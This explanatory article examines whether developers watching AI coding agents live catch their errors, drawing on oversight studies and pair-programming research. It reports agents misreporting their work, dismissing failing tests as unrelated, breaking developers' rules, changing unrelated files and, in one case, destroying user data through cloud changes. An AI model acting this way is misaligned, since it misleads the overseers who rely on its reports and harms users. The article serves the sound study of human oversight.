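# Does watching an AI coding agent in real time catch its errors?

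## What does watching a coding agent mean, and what counts as catching an error?

An AI coding agent is a program built around a large language model. It reads the files of a software project, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it marks the task as done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Earlier AI tools for programmers suggested the next line or function, which the programmer accepted or rejected. An agent does the whole task, so the programmer only sets the task, watches the work and decides whether to accept the result. How much protection watching gives depends on when the programmer looks, what the screen shows and what counts as an error.

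### One small task from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer at an online bookshop types, "Orders of $50 or more should ship free. Leave the payment code alone." The agent searches the project for the word "shipping", opens the file that computes delivery charges and the file that tests it, and writes a two-sentence plan. It changes one line so that delivery is free if the total is greater than 50, then runs the tests. One fails because it still checks that an $80 order is charged for delivery. The agent corrects that test and runs them all again, and all 14 pass. It reports that orders over $50 now ship free and that all tests pass.

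This code has a bug. The developer wrote "$50 or more", but the code checks for "greater than 50", so a customer whose basket comes to exactly $50 will pay for delivery. No test covers that amount.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how such a run works in Codex. The software around the model sends it the developer's message, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. The software carries out any request, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. Everything from the developer's message to that final message is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According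 to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context, so the bookshop agent's final message reports the agent's own judgment of its work.

An agent's trace is the running record of what it read, wrote, ran and said. A watcher sees file names, commands, changed lines, test output and some commentary, but usually less than the full trace. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Claude Code shortens calls to some outside services to a line such as "Called slack 3 times" unless the user opens the detailed view. Some tool results are also collapsed, and Anthropic tells users to click on them for the full output. An optional "focus view", which Anthropic (2026) added in the spring, shows only the last prompt, a one-line summary of tool use and the final response. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* contrasts Claude Code's compact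 default with the detailed default of its own agent, Qwen Code. The model's reasoning is even harder to follow. In the Codex data that Bolin prints, it appears as a short summary, with the rest encrypted.

One person watching the bookshop task might therefore see the full text of the changed line. Another might see only that one line of one file had changed, and couldn't find the bug however closely they watched.

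### When the person looks

Live watching means following the agent's work as it happens, with the power to interrupt. In step approval, the agent pauses before an action and shows a permission prompt so the person can allow or refuse it. After-the-fact review means reading and testing the finished change before it joins the shared code, usually using a diff, a list of the lines added and removed.

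| | When the person looks | What they see | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live watching | During the turn | The trace, as far as the display shows it | The rest of the turn |
| Step approval | Before one action | A single command or edit | That action, before it has any effect |
| After-the-fact review | After the agent's closing message | The whole diff, plus the results of any test the reviewer runs | The merge into the shared code |

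The last column matters most when the agent does something other than edit files. In Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress. A user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, which reads it once the current calls finish. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a watcher who notices a bad edit a minute late can still rewind. Anthropic warns that rewinding can't undo actions on remote systems such as databases, outside services and deployments. A watcher has to stop those actions before they take effect.

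Step approval removes that race but constantly interrupts the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the product's earlier default, under which the user had to approve every file write and shell command. That behaviour is still available as Manual mode, but Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the usual starting point for interactive sessions. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Another setting allows file edits without a prompt, for people who would rather read the diff afterwards. Users can switch between these three kinds of supervision with a keystroke.

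With step approval, the developer would see the faulty line in the bookshop bug and have to approve or reject it. To catch the error, they would have to remember the exact wording of the request, and they would not yet know which amounts the tests use.

Developers draw similar lines. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working on their own projects, then asked them to draw how they supervise. The researchers started from an older framework by Sheridan, made for aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, which treats inspecting the result as part of monitoring, but the developers separated the two. They also added a waiting stage, in which the agent runs while the person does something else, and some moved back and forth between monitoring and waiting within one run. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight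 of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and likewise separated real-time monitoring, which these developers rarely did, from review afterwards. The researchers also counted two forms of oversight that happen before the agent starts, setting limits and planning jointly with the agent, which mostly change which errors it makes.

"Someone was watching", then, can describe a person reading every line or a person glancing over between other jobs.

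### What can go wrong

The bookshop bug is a silent defect, meaning it passes the available checks and gives no outward sign. A misspelled variable name would have been a visible failure, because it would have crashed the tests. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this difference. They gave 36 participants agent-written code that was correct, wrong but passing the supplied checks, or wrong and failing them with a comment that pointed to the problem.

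One of their silent defects shows how hard such errors can be to detect. The agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and a reasonable test with a cancelled charge would not. The defect can be found by reading the code or by running a test that pairs a charge with an equal refund, since the balance should then be zero.

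A busy watcher can dismiss a visible failure if the agent says it isn't related to its work. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark on which agents extend software through a series of stages, reports that when a stage ended with tests still failing, the agent described the failure as unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of 367 cases. Such an explanation gives the watcher a reason to move on, whether or not it is true.

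Many errors are not coding errors. An agent can misread an instruction. If a bookshop customer has a $60 basket and a $15 coupon, the agent might use the $60 total when the developer meant the $45 total after the discount. The code then does what the agent intended, but not what the developer asked for. An agent can also take a harmful action, such as emptying a database of real orders to get a clean test run. The diff might be flawless, so someone who reads only the finished code will not find the error. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) measured milder oversteps. Depending on the agent and model, up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks changed unrelated files, and up to 53% of runs on system tasks disturbed the surrounding environment, for example by installing packages. The agents still appeared to complete their tasks.

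For the mix in real use, the largest collection comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 logged sessions for moments when a developer pushed back, and kept 16,118 episodes. An episode can carry more than one label:

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% |
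| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 12% |
| Went beyond the request | 10% |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% |

The cases are often mundane. One developer asked whether a page could have pagination, got infinite scroll, and had to ask how to reach the next page. Another agent said all ten of its tasks were complete, and the developer reported a database error in the next message. In about nine out of ten episodes, the harm was wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the developer said the agent's changes to a cloud configuration had destroyed user data.

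These shares cover only episodes that a developer noticed and complained about. They leave out defects that nobody saw, so 18% probably understates faulty code. Tang and colleagues concede that their count also omits small coding errors that developers quietly fix. The data cannot show how often developers catch errors, because they don't include the errors developers missed.

Omissions can be hard for a watcher to notice because nothing wrong appears on the screen. The missing test for a $50 order is one example. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested whether coding agents follow the rules they receive, and in 77% of its 8,440 failures the agent did too little, for instance by skipping a required action. Most of that imbalance comes from the test, which had over three times as many rules against doing too little as rules against overstepping. Agents failed the two kinds at similar rates, 24% and 21%.

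### Counting catches

The catch rate is the share of errors that the person detects. A false alarm is correct work that the person treats as wrong. In an invented example, a developer accepts or objects to each of 100 finished tasks, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Work contains an error | Work is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer objects | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Developer accepts | 12 | 72 | 84 |
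| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The catch rate is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The false alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The developer accepts 84% of the work.

If a second colleague reviews the same 100 tasks and objects only to 16 faulty ones, the catch rate doubles to 80%, but the acceptance rate is still 84%. If a third colleague objects to 16 correct tasks and accepts every faulty one, the catch rate is zero and the acceptance rate is again 84%.

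This matters because acceptance rates are easy to log and people like to quote them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may, but the figure can't establish it, since most prompts concern harmless commands, as Anthropic grants. If 3 prompts in 100 were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would approve 97% of prompts and still catch every dangerous one. Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items were bad, so experimenters plant errors themselves, called seeded defects.

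A catch rate on its own can also make a reviewer look better than they are, because a reviewer who objects to everything catches every error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI models, not people, as reviewers of 47 seeded defects and 69 sound changes. Depending on the model, they caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes, and the model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound changes. For someone watching an agent live, each false alarm means stopping an agent that was doing fine.

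### Four conditions for a catch

For a developer watching live to catch the bookshop bug, the faulty line must appear on the screen while they are looking. They must then recognise that "greater than 50" differs from "50 or more" and act before the change reaches customers.

Put invented probabilities on these: 0.8 for looking, 0.6 for the evidence being visible, 0.6 for recognising it and 0.9 for acting in time. Each is conditional on the steps before it, so that 0.6 for recognition means 0.6 among the occasions when the developer is looking and the line is there to see. That is why one may multiply them:

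0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

About three in four such bugs get through, even though no single figure looks alarming. Perfect attention alone raises the share caught only to 0.32. A display that shows the faulty line nine times in ten raises it to 0.39. We would need to measure where real people lose the most, and Dissanayake and colleagues found losses at several stages of checking.

The weak point also depends on the form of oversight. A permission prompt pauses the work and shows the proposed action, so the main difficulty is recognizing that the action is wrong. Someone reviewing the work afterward can produce evidence that never appeared on screen, for example by placing a $50 test order. But if the agent emptied the orders database while working, the reviewer is too late to prevent it, and a live watcher may have had less than a second to stop it.

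## How closely do developers watch agents, and when do they step in?

Most turns leave little time for watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. For Claude Code, the researchers timed each turn from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and over several months the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds.

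The longest turns did get longer, with the 99.9th percentile (the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds) rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median ones. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic credits it partly to users trusting the agent with more. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people were also returning from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

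Newer logs also contain mostly short turns and a few very long ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, through September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, nine in ten ended within 90 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These volunteers are early adopters and may not resemble Anthropic's customers, so the difference between 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and 20 seconds here is weak evidence that turns are getting shorter.

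Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, found that an average prompt led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, although a few very long turns raise the average and the median turn produces less. Users who seemed expert at the task are best placed to recognise an error, but they also have the most to read, at about 3,200 words per prompt compared with 600 for novices.

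### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's February study also tracked how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

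According to Anthropic, both trends arise because new users check each action at the permission prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the experienced users' approach as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

The reasons for interrupting give this partial support. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

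| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The requirements had changed | 5% |

The remaining third have less common reasons. If the same mix holds for experienced users, the largest category is about 3 in every 100 turns, and in some of those the developer is adding a fact they forgot to mention. Users can also notice a hanging agent without reading any of its code.

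The change in approval habits might explain the rise in interruptions without anyone watching more closely. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Suppose the interruption rate within each mode never changes, and treat the share of sessions as the share of turns. Then a move from 20% to 40% auto-approval lifts the overall rate from 5% to 9% only if users interrupt 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others:

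0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Anthropic doesn't publish the two rates separately. A 21-fold difference seems implausible, so the switch in habits probably explains only part of the rise.

Closer attention could explain the rest, but so could other factors. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted often from the start. New users in that period began with manual approval because it was the default. The curve might look quite different now that auto mode is the usual starting point.

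### What an interruption leaves out

Even if Anthropic is right about attention, an interruption shows only that someone was looking at that moment. Suppose Ana and Ben each interrupt 9 turns in 100, always because of a real error. If Ana's agent made 9 errors and Ben's made 45, Ana caught all of them and Ben caught a fifth, even though they interrupted at the same rate.

Baumann and colleagues compared real sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the human and the agent shared the writing. Users interrupted and objected at similar rates in both, even though a security scanner flagged about three times as many new weaknesses in the agent-written changes (0.47 per 1,000 committed lines, compared with 0.15 in the shared ones). The agent-written code may have contained more weaknesses to begin with, and a scanner's flag isn't a confirmed vulnerability.

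Anthropic's data show interventions rising among experienced customers but falling among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats the fall as a sign that the agent needed less help, and the rise among customers as a sign of attentive supervision. Both readings may be correct. If so, the number of interventions can't measure the quality of the agent's work or of the supervision without a separate count of errors.

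In the June study, among sessions that had run into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. However, the model that rated expertise did so partly by checking whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so people who catch errors were more likely to be labeled experts.

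### What developers say they do

Interviews and surveys can capture watching that logs don't record. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers in July and August 2025. Of the four forms of oversight (setting limits, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards), the developers talked most about review. Most never deliberately looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did look only skimmed it. An unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns often alerted them to a problem. Both are signs that an agent has gone off track, but a silent defect can occur without either.

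One developer found that an agent rarely got back on track after a correction, so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.
Catching an error early then avoids the rest of a bad run but still loses the work already done. The developers split jobs into small tasks while planning. The researchers suspect that this made live watching seem unnecessary, because the developers soon had a result to inspect. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 spoke to them before the longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length.

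The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. Others accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, so they would have missed the bookshop bug.

The title of a study from the same period, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, suggests much tighter supervision. ("Vibing" means trusting the agent's code without careful review.) Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more. Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. Three on unfamiliar tasks didn't necessarily read the code, but closely monitored the agent's decisions and the program's output. Two of those three refused software packages the agent tried to install. The remaining developer wrote the code himself and used the agent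 for explanations.

The developers exercised much of this control before or after the agent ran. They wrote or revised plans, asked for a median of about two steps per prompt, then read the diff or tried the program. Four followed the agent's reasoning as it worked. So the study doesn't really contradict Dhanorkar and colleagues. Both describe people who keep close control of the agent and check the result, and small steps make live watching less necessary.

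These findings may overstate how closely developers usually watch their agents. The 13 developers were thinking aloud on a video call with researchers, which made it hard to ignore the agent. The survey went to people active around AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and relied on their own descriptions, so nobody could check claims such as one respondent's "always reading the output and steering".

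Park and colleagues give the fullest account of live watching. The developers in their study read the agent's reasoning, followed its commands and file changes, and looked at intermediate results. They sometimes sent the agent a further instruction while it ran, but if they saw a fundamental problem, they stopped it and went back to planning. They didn't always watch continuously. One described reading for a bit, doing something else, then returning and stopping the agent if something seemed "really off". Another did other work or watched YouTube between checks.

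The most recent survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), questioned 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). About a third had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky command or touch a file it should have left alone.

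Many of the errors in that list involve the agent going in the wrong direction. A watcher can spot those from a plan or a file name, but has to read the line of code to find a wrong comparison sign. The list doesn't show that wrong directions are more common, since people can only report the problems they noticed.

### Comparing what people say with what logs record

Four of these sources allow a rough comparison between what developers do during a run and what they do afterwards. The row for Park and colleagues comes from a second part of their work, in which they categorized developers' discussions on Reddit.

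| Evidence | While the agent works | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: 203 survey responses | 57% say they watch and intervene | 56% say they inspect diffs |
| Huang and colleagues: 13 observed developers | 4 followed the agent's reasoning | 9 reviewed every change |
| Park and colleagues: 1,114 forum excerpts | 73 concern monitoring | 366 concern review |
| Baumann and colleagues: Claude Code logs | Users interrupt 4.5% of turns | Users object after 45.7% of turns |

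In the survey, watching appears about as common as reading diffs. The other three rows suggest that developers more often check afterwards, and in the logs objections outnumber interruptions ten to one.

The 57% is a share of people and the 4.5% is a share of turns, so both can be true. A developer who interrupts one turn in twenty can honestly claim to watch and intervene when needed. The logs don't show whether that developer was reading during the other nineteen turns.

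The ten-to-one ratio partly reflects the agent's speed. If a turn lasts 20 seconds and the developer needs 25 to spot a mistake and start typing, the objection counts as coming after the turn, even though the developer watched all of it. A language model also decided which messages counted as objections, and it may have misclassified some. Even so, the logs fit the interviews better than they fit the idea that developers routinely stop errors mid-run.

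How closely developers watch an agent seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked respondents how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work for about 2%. A team therefore can't assume that its developers watch agents more closely on riskier work.

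In the same survey, 63% of developers rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said that agents reduced their workload. The activity most often rated this way was understanding code they hadn't written, at 59%. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of submissions, mostly for suspiciously fast answers.

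### Several agents at once

A developer who starts a second agent while the first is running can't read both screens at once. For most people this is still an occasional problem. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that 84% of Claude Code users in its data peaked at one or two simultaneous agents over 30 days, while 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% at four or more. The figures for OpenAI's Codex are similar. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

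Heavy users are more likely to run several agents at once. According to Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of the company's staff users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. Over a ten-hour working day, that would mean an average of more than six agents running at once. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, warn that its staff aren't typical, since they face no usage limits and know the models unusually well.

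In the bookshop example, which uses invented figures, a developer watching one agent had a 0.8 chance of looking when the faulty line appeared and caught about 26% of such errors overall. If the developer splits the same attention evenly over three agents, the chance of looking at the right one falls to about 0.27, and the catch rate falls to about 9%. If each agent makes 100 such errors, the developer still catches 26 in total but misses 274 instead of 74.

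Developers can do better than an even split, for example by watching the risky job and ignoring the routine one. They can also read three finished diffs one after another, which is one reason parallel work pushes checking towards the end. But checking at the end doesn't stop an agent from deleting a database. It also leaves more to keep track of, and 58% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found tracking changes across files, sessions or agents very or extremely demanding. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were also somewhat more likely to say that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the survey can't show whether either causes the other.

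Someone supervising several agents might instead wait for one to ask for help, but it is unclear how well that works. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found in their logs that users interrupted more often than Claude Code asked, in 4.5% of turns compared with about 3%. In either case, an agent that confidently misreads an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

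Some developers use software to watch their agents. In the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer had set up monitors for agents that hang. Another had built a relay that passes messages between two agents, and freezes and alerts the developer if anything "weird" happens. These developers can look away until they get an alert, but an error such as free delivery starting at an order total one cent too high would probably not trigger one.

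## Does a second programmer at the screen reduce errors?

In pair programming, two programmers write the same code at one computer. The driver types, and the navigator follows and comments. The idea goes back to the 1950s and became well known around 2000 as part of Extreme Programming, a way of building software in small, constantly tested steps. Researchers have tested pairing for longer than any other way of following code as someone writes it, so it offers a first estimate of how much live watching might help.

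Kent Beck, whose book made Extreme Programming popular, gave the two people different jobs. The driver works out how to write the current piece of code, while the partner considers whether the whole approach will work and which cases might still fail. Laurie Williams and Robert Kessler, who wrote a widely cited handbook on pairing, also expected the partner, or navigator, to watch for small slips such as typos and calls to the wrong function. In the bookshop example, a navigator might see the driver type "greater than 50" and point out that an order of exactly $50 should ship free too, and the driver would fix it in seconds.

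### The average effect on quality

Hannay, Dyba and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of pair programming*, combined 18 experiments that compared pairs with people programming alone. Fourteen of them measured the quality of the code, for example by how many tests it passed or whether the solution was correct. To put these different measures on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the usual spread within a group:

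g ≈ (average for pairs − average for individuals) ÷ standard deviation

The full formula also shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate it. If individuals pass 60 of 100 tests on average, pairs pass 65, and the standard deviation is 20, g is about 0.25.

The combined effect is 0.23 under a fixed-effects model and 0.33 under a random-effects model. The fixed-effects model assumes that every experiment measured the same true effect, so the largest experiments dominate the average. The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between experiments, which gives small experiments more weight. It is more realistic here because the results varied more than chance alone would explain. But its higher figure also means that small experiments tended to find larger benefits than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish the small experiments that turned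 out well and shelve the others.

Hannay and colleagues found signs of this publication bias. Corrections for it usually estimate, from the lopsidedness of the published results, how many unfavourable ones are missing, then add stand-ins for them and recalculate. Here the correction removes most of the effect:

| | Fixed effects | Random effects |
|---|---|---|
| Published effect (g) | 0.23 | 0.33 |
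| Chance that a random pair beats a random individual | 56% | 59% |
| Corrected effect (g) | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Chance that a random pair beats a random individual | 51% | 52% |

The percentages follow from g if the results in each group form a bell curve and the two curves have the same spread. A figure of 50% would mean that pairing makes no difference.

The researchers warn that the corrected figures only test how much the conclusion could depend on missing studies. Small experiments might show larger effects for another reason, such as harder tasks, in which case the correction removes a real benefit. So the average benefit is probably modest and could be close to nothing.

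The average also combines opposite results. Hannay and colleagues found that pairs wrote better code than individuals on complex tasks but spent considerably more effort on it. On simple tasks, pairs finished sooner but their code was noticeably worse. A second person at the screen can apparently leave the code with more errors, so that person probably does more than catch them.

Many of the underlying experiments are weak evidence about professional work. Ververs, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *A Grounded Theory on the Teacher and Student Roles in Pair Programming*, point out that the tasks were small and most participants were students. Vanhanen and Mäntylä, in *A Systematic Mapping Study of Empirical Studies*, report that only five of the 18 experiments used professionals. In the most cited student experiment, 28 students chose to work in pairs and 13 worked alone. The pairs' code passed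 more tests, but stronger students may have been more willing to pair up.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. Vanhanen and Mäntylä catalogued 154 papers on pair programming in industry, and quality was among the most studied topics, but they didn't combine the results into a newer estimate of the effect. Prechelt, whose group has studied pairs since 2004, considers some of the research on the benefits of pairing reasonable but much of it inconclusive or misleading.

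### Professionals on a simple and a complex system

One of the 18 experiments comes much closer to real work. For *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise* (2007), Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues hired 295 Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK for a day. Ninety-nine worked alone and the rest formed 98 pairs. They made several changes to an existing program, which had two versions, one with a simpler design and one with a more complex design.

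Overall, pairs were no more likely than individuals to get the changes right, and they spent 84% more person-hours on correct solutions. At that rate, a task that takes one person 10 hours would take a pair 9.2 hours, or 18.4 person-hours in total, so the pair would finish 48 minutes sooner.

The results for the two designs differed:

| | Correct solutions | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler system | No significant difference | Pairs 20% faster |
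| More complex system | Pairs 48% more | No significant difference |

The gain in correctness went mainly to junior consultants, and the time saved on the simpler system mainly to intermediate and senior ones.

The 48% compares the share of pairs who got the complex task right with the share of individuals who did, so it isn't a catch rate. The same increase can mean a large or a fairly small reduction in errors, depending on how often individuals succeed. If half of them do, pairs reach 74%, and the share of wrong solutions falls from 50% to 26%, or by nearly half. If only 30% do, pairs reach about 44%, and the share of wrong solutions falls from 70% to 56%, or by a fifth.

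The comparison is also imperfect because the 99 individuals had done their tasks in an earlier experiment. Programmers weren't randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, so the groups may have differed from the start. But the pairs had only a day together, and Arisholm and colleagues think the benefits could be larger on bigger tasks or once partners are used to each other.

A second programmer may help most when the first would often fail alone. A senior consultant making a small change to a simple program leaves few errors for anyone to find.

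### What navigators do

These experiments compare results, so they can't show how a pair avoids an error. For that, researchers have recorded pairs at work.

For *Pair Programming and the Mysterious Role of the Navigator*, Bryant, Romero and du Boulay recorded 24 one-hour sessions at four companies, with programmers who had been pairing for at least six months. They sorted 14,886 spoken sentences by level of detail, from the spelling and punctuation of the code to the real-world problem it was meant to solve. If navigators act as proofreaders, they should talk about spelling and punctuation much more than drivers do.

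Navigators made few corrections. An average session had 620 sentences, and 14 of them, or about 2%, were in the category that included corrections. Navigators spoke 53% of those 14, or about seven an hour each. Some sentences in the category weren't corrections, such as when a navigator told the driver to type three dots. Navigators also didn't spend more of their time than drivers on the big picture. Both mostly discussed blocks of code, such as "the error handling".

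Navigators may still have caught many errors, because the researchers sorted sentences by subject, whether or not they corrected anything. A remark about the $50 limit would have counted as talk about program details or about the business rule. The researchers also set aside 57% of sentences as unrelated to any level of detail or too vague to place. But the study is evidence against the idea that a navigator checks each line as it appears and points out slips.

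For *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt spent four months sitting behind pairs from two software teams in the San Francisco Bay Area. They found no consistent division of labour apart from the typing. Their transcripts also show how pairs catch errors. In one, the navigator mentioned a part of the data that the driver seemed to have forgotten. Nothing on the screen was wrong, because the error was an omission. Moments later the navigator suggested a change, and before the code was on the screen, the driver pointed out that it also had to work when a value was zero. The navigator then thought of a simpler version that covered every case.

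In *Collaboration in Pair Programming*, Plonka, Segal and colleagues (2011) report on 21 sessions they filmed at four companies in Germany. For a third of the time, nobody touched the keyboard or mouse, mostly because the pair were talking, sketching on paper or waiting for the computer. They swapped roles about 16 times an hour on average. The navigator started 82% of the swaps, usually by reaching for the mouse or keyboard without a word. The researchers argue that someone who can take over mid-task without an explanation must have been following closely. That seems right for many swaps, although in some the navigator only wanted to point at something on the screen.

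Bryant and colleagues suggest that pairs work as a "tag team", in which a partner who has kept up can take over when the driver has too much to think about. They also discuss other ways pairing might improve code, none of which requires the navigator to spot a mistake on the screen. Explaining an idea aloud can expose a flaw in it, a partner can question an assumption the driver would have kept, and people may take more care when a critical colleague is watching.

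### When the partner stops following

Pairs don't always work this well. One team Chong and Hurlbutt observed normally gave each partner a keyboard but briefly tried sharing one. A developer recalled how he behaved without his own: "You do the work! I am drinking coffee right now!" When he had a keyboard, he was always thinking about what to type and when to jump in. The few pairs the researchers saw sharing a keyboard also seemed more easily distracted, and the team soon went back to two keyboards per pair.

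In *Disengagement in pair programming* (2012), Plonka, Sharp and Van der Linden examined why partners stop following, again using recordings of 21 sessions in industry. They found five causes: interruptions, how the pair divided the work, tasks that were too simple, time pressure, and social pressure on people who were new to pairing. Sometimes the partners agreed to split up for a while to solve a problem faster. In the worse cases, one partner dropped out and could no longer follow or contribute to the work. Boredom with simple tasks might help explain why pairs wrote worse code on them in the meta-analysis, though neither study tested that.

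A gap in knowledge can also make one partner passive. In one session that Chong and Hurlbutt describe, a senior navigator dictated code down to the punctuation while a newer colleague typed. Another developer said he was largely passive when he joined a task on its second or third day, because he didn't want to hold his partner up with questions. Ververs and colleagues cite a study of 587 students by Bowman and colleagues, in which students with a more experienced partner put in less effort, typed less and understood less of the material.

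Even a navigator who notices a problem has to persuade the driver. When two equally skilled partners disagreed about something minor, the one typing often went ahead anyway. In one debugging session, the navigator told the driver to skip to the next stopping point in the program, but the driver politely refused and carried on line by line.

Some habits seem to keep both partners involved by making the navigator do more than watch. In sessions where partners stayed attentive under similar conditions, Plonka and colleagues saw pairs talk through what they were doing, ask when something was unclear and encourage the less experienced person to drive.

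Pairing may also weaken later checks. Vanhanen and Lassenius had three student teams work in pairs and two work solo on the same 400-hour project. The pair teams wrote code with fewer defects but tested the whole system less carefully, and they delivered software with more defects than the solo teams did. With only five teams, the difference could easily be chance, but the pairs may have relied too much on having checked the code as they wrote it. A developer who has watched an agent work might be tempted to skip the final test for the same reason.

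### How far the comparison with agents holds

Ververs and colleagues quote Beck, who defines pair programming as a dialogue between two people trying to program, design and test together: "It isn't one person programming while another person watches." According to O'Reilly's *Pair Programming*, a section of a programming textbook, the navigator's job is to think, and pointing out missing semicolons is just annoying.

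The effect in the meta-analysis therefore reflects talking, designing and swapping roles as well as watching. Nobody knows how much each contributes, because comparing pairs with individuals can't separate them. If watching accounted for a third of the random-effects estimate, for example, its share would be a g of 0.11.

Watching an agent could also reduce errors more than pair programming does. A navigator catches only the errors that a human driver makes and doesn't notice. An agent makes a different mix of errors, and some may be easier for a person to see. Tang and colleagues found that agents often misread requests. The developer who wrote the request is better placed than anyone to notice this. In a human pair, by contrast, both partners may have the same wrong idea of what the customer wants.

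The developer also has more authority than a navigator, and can stop the agent with one key without having to persuade a colleague or risk offending one. The developer can ask questions that a junior programmer might be embarrassed to ask a senior one, and can take ten minutes to understand an answer without making anyone impatient. A developer who loses track can scroll back through as much of the trace as the display shows, whereas a navigator has to ask the driver to go back over it.

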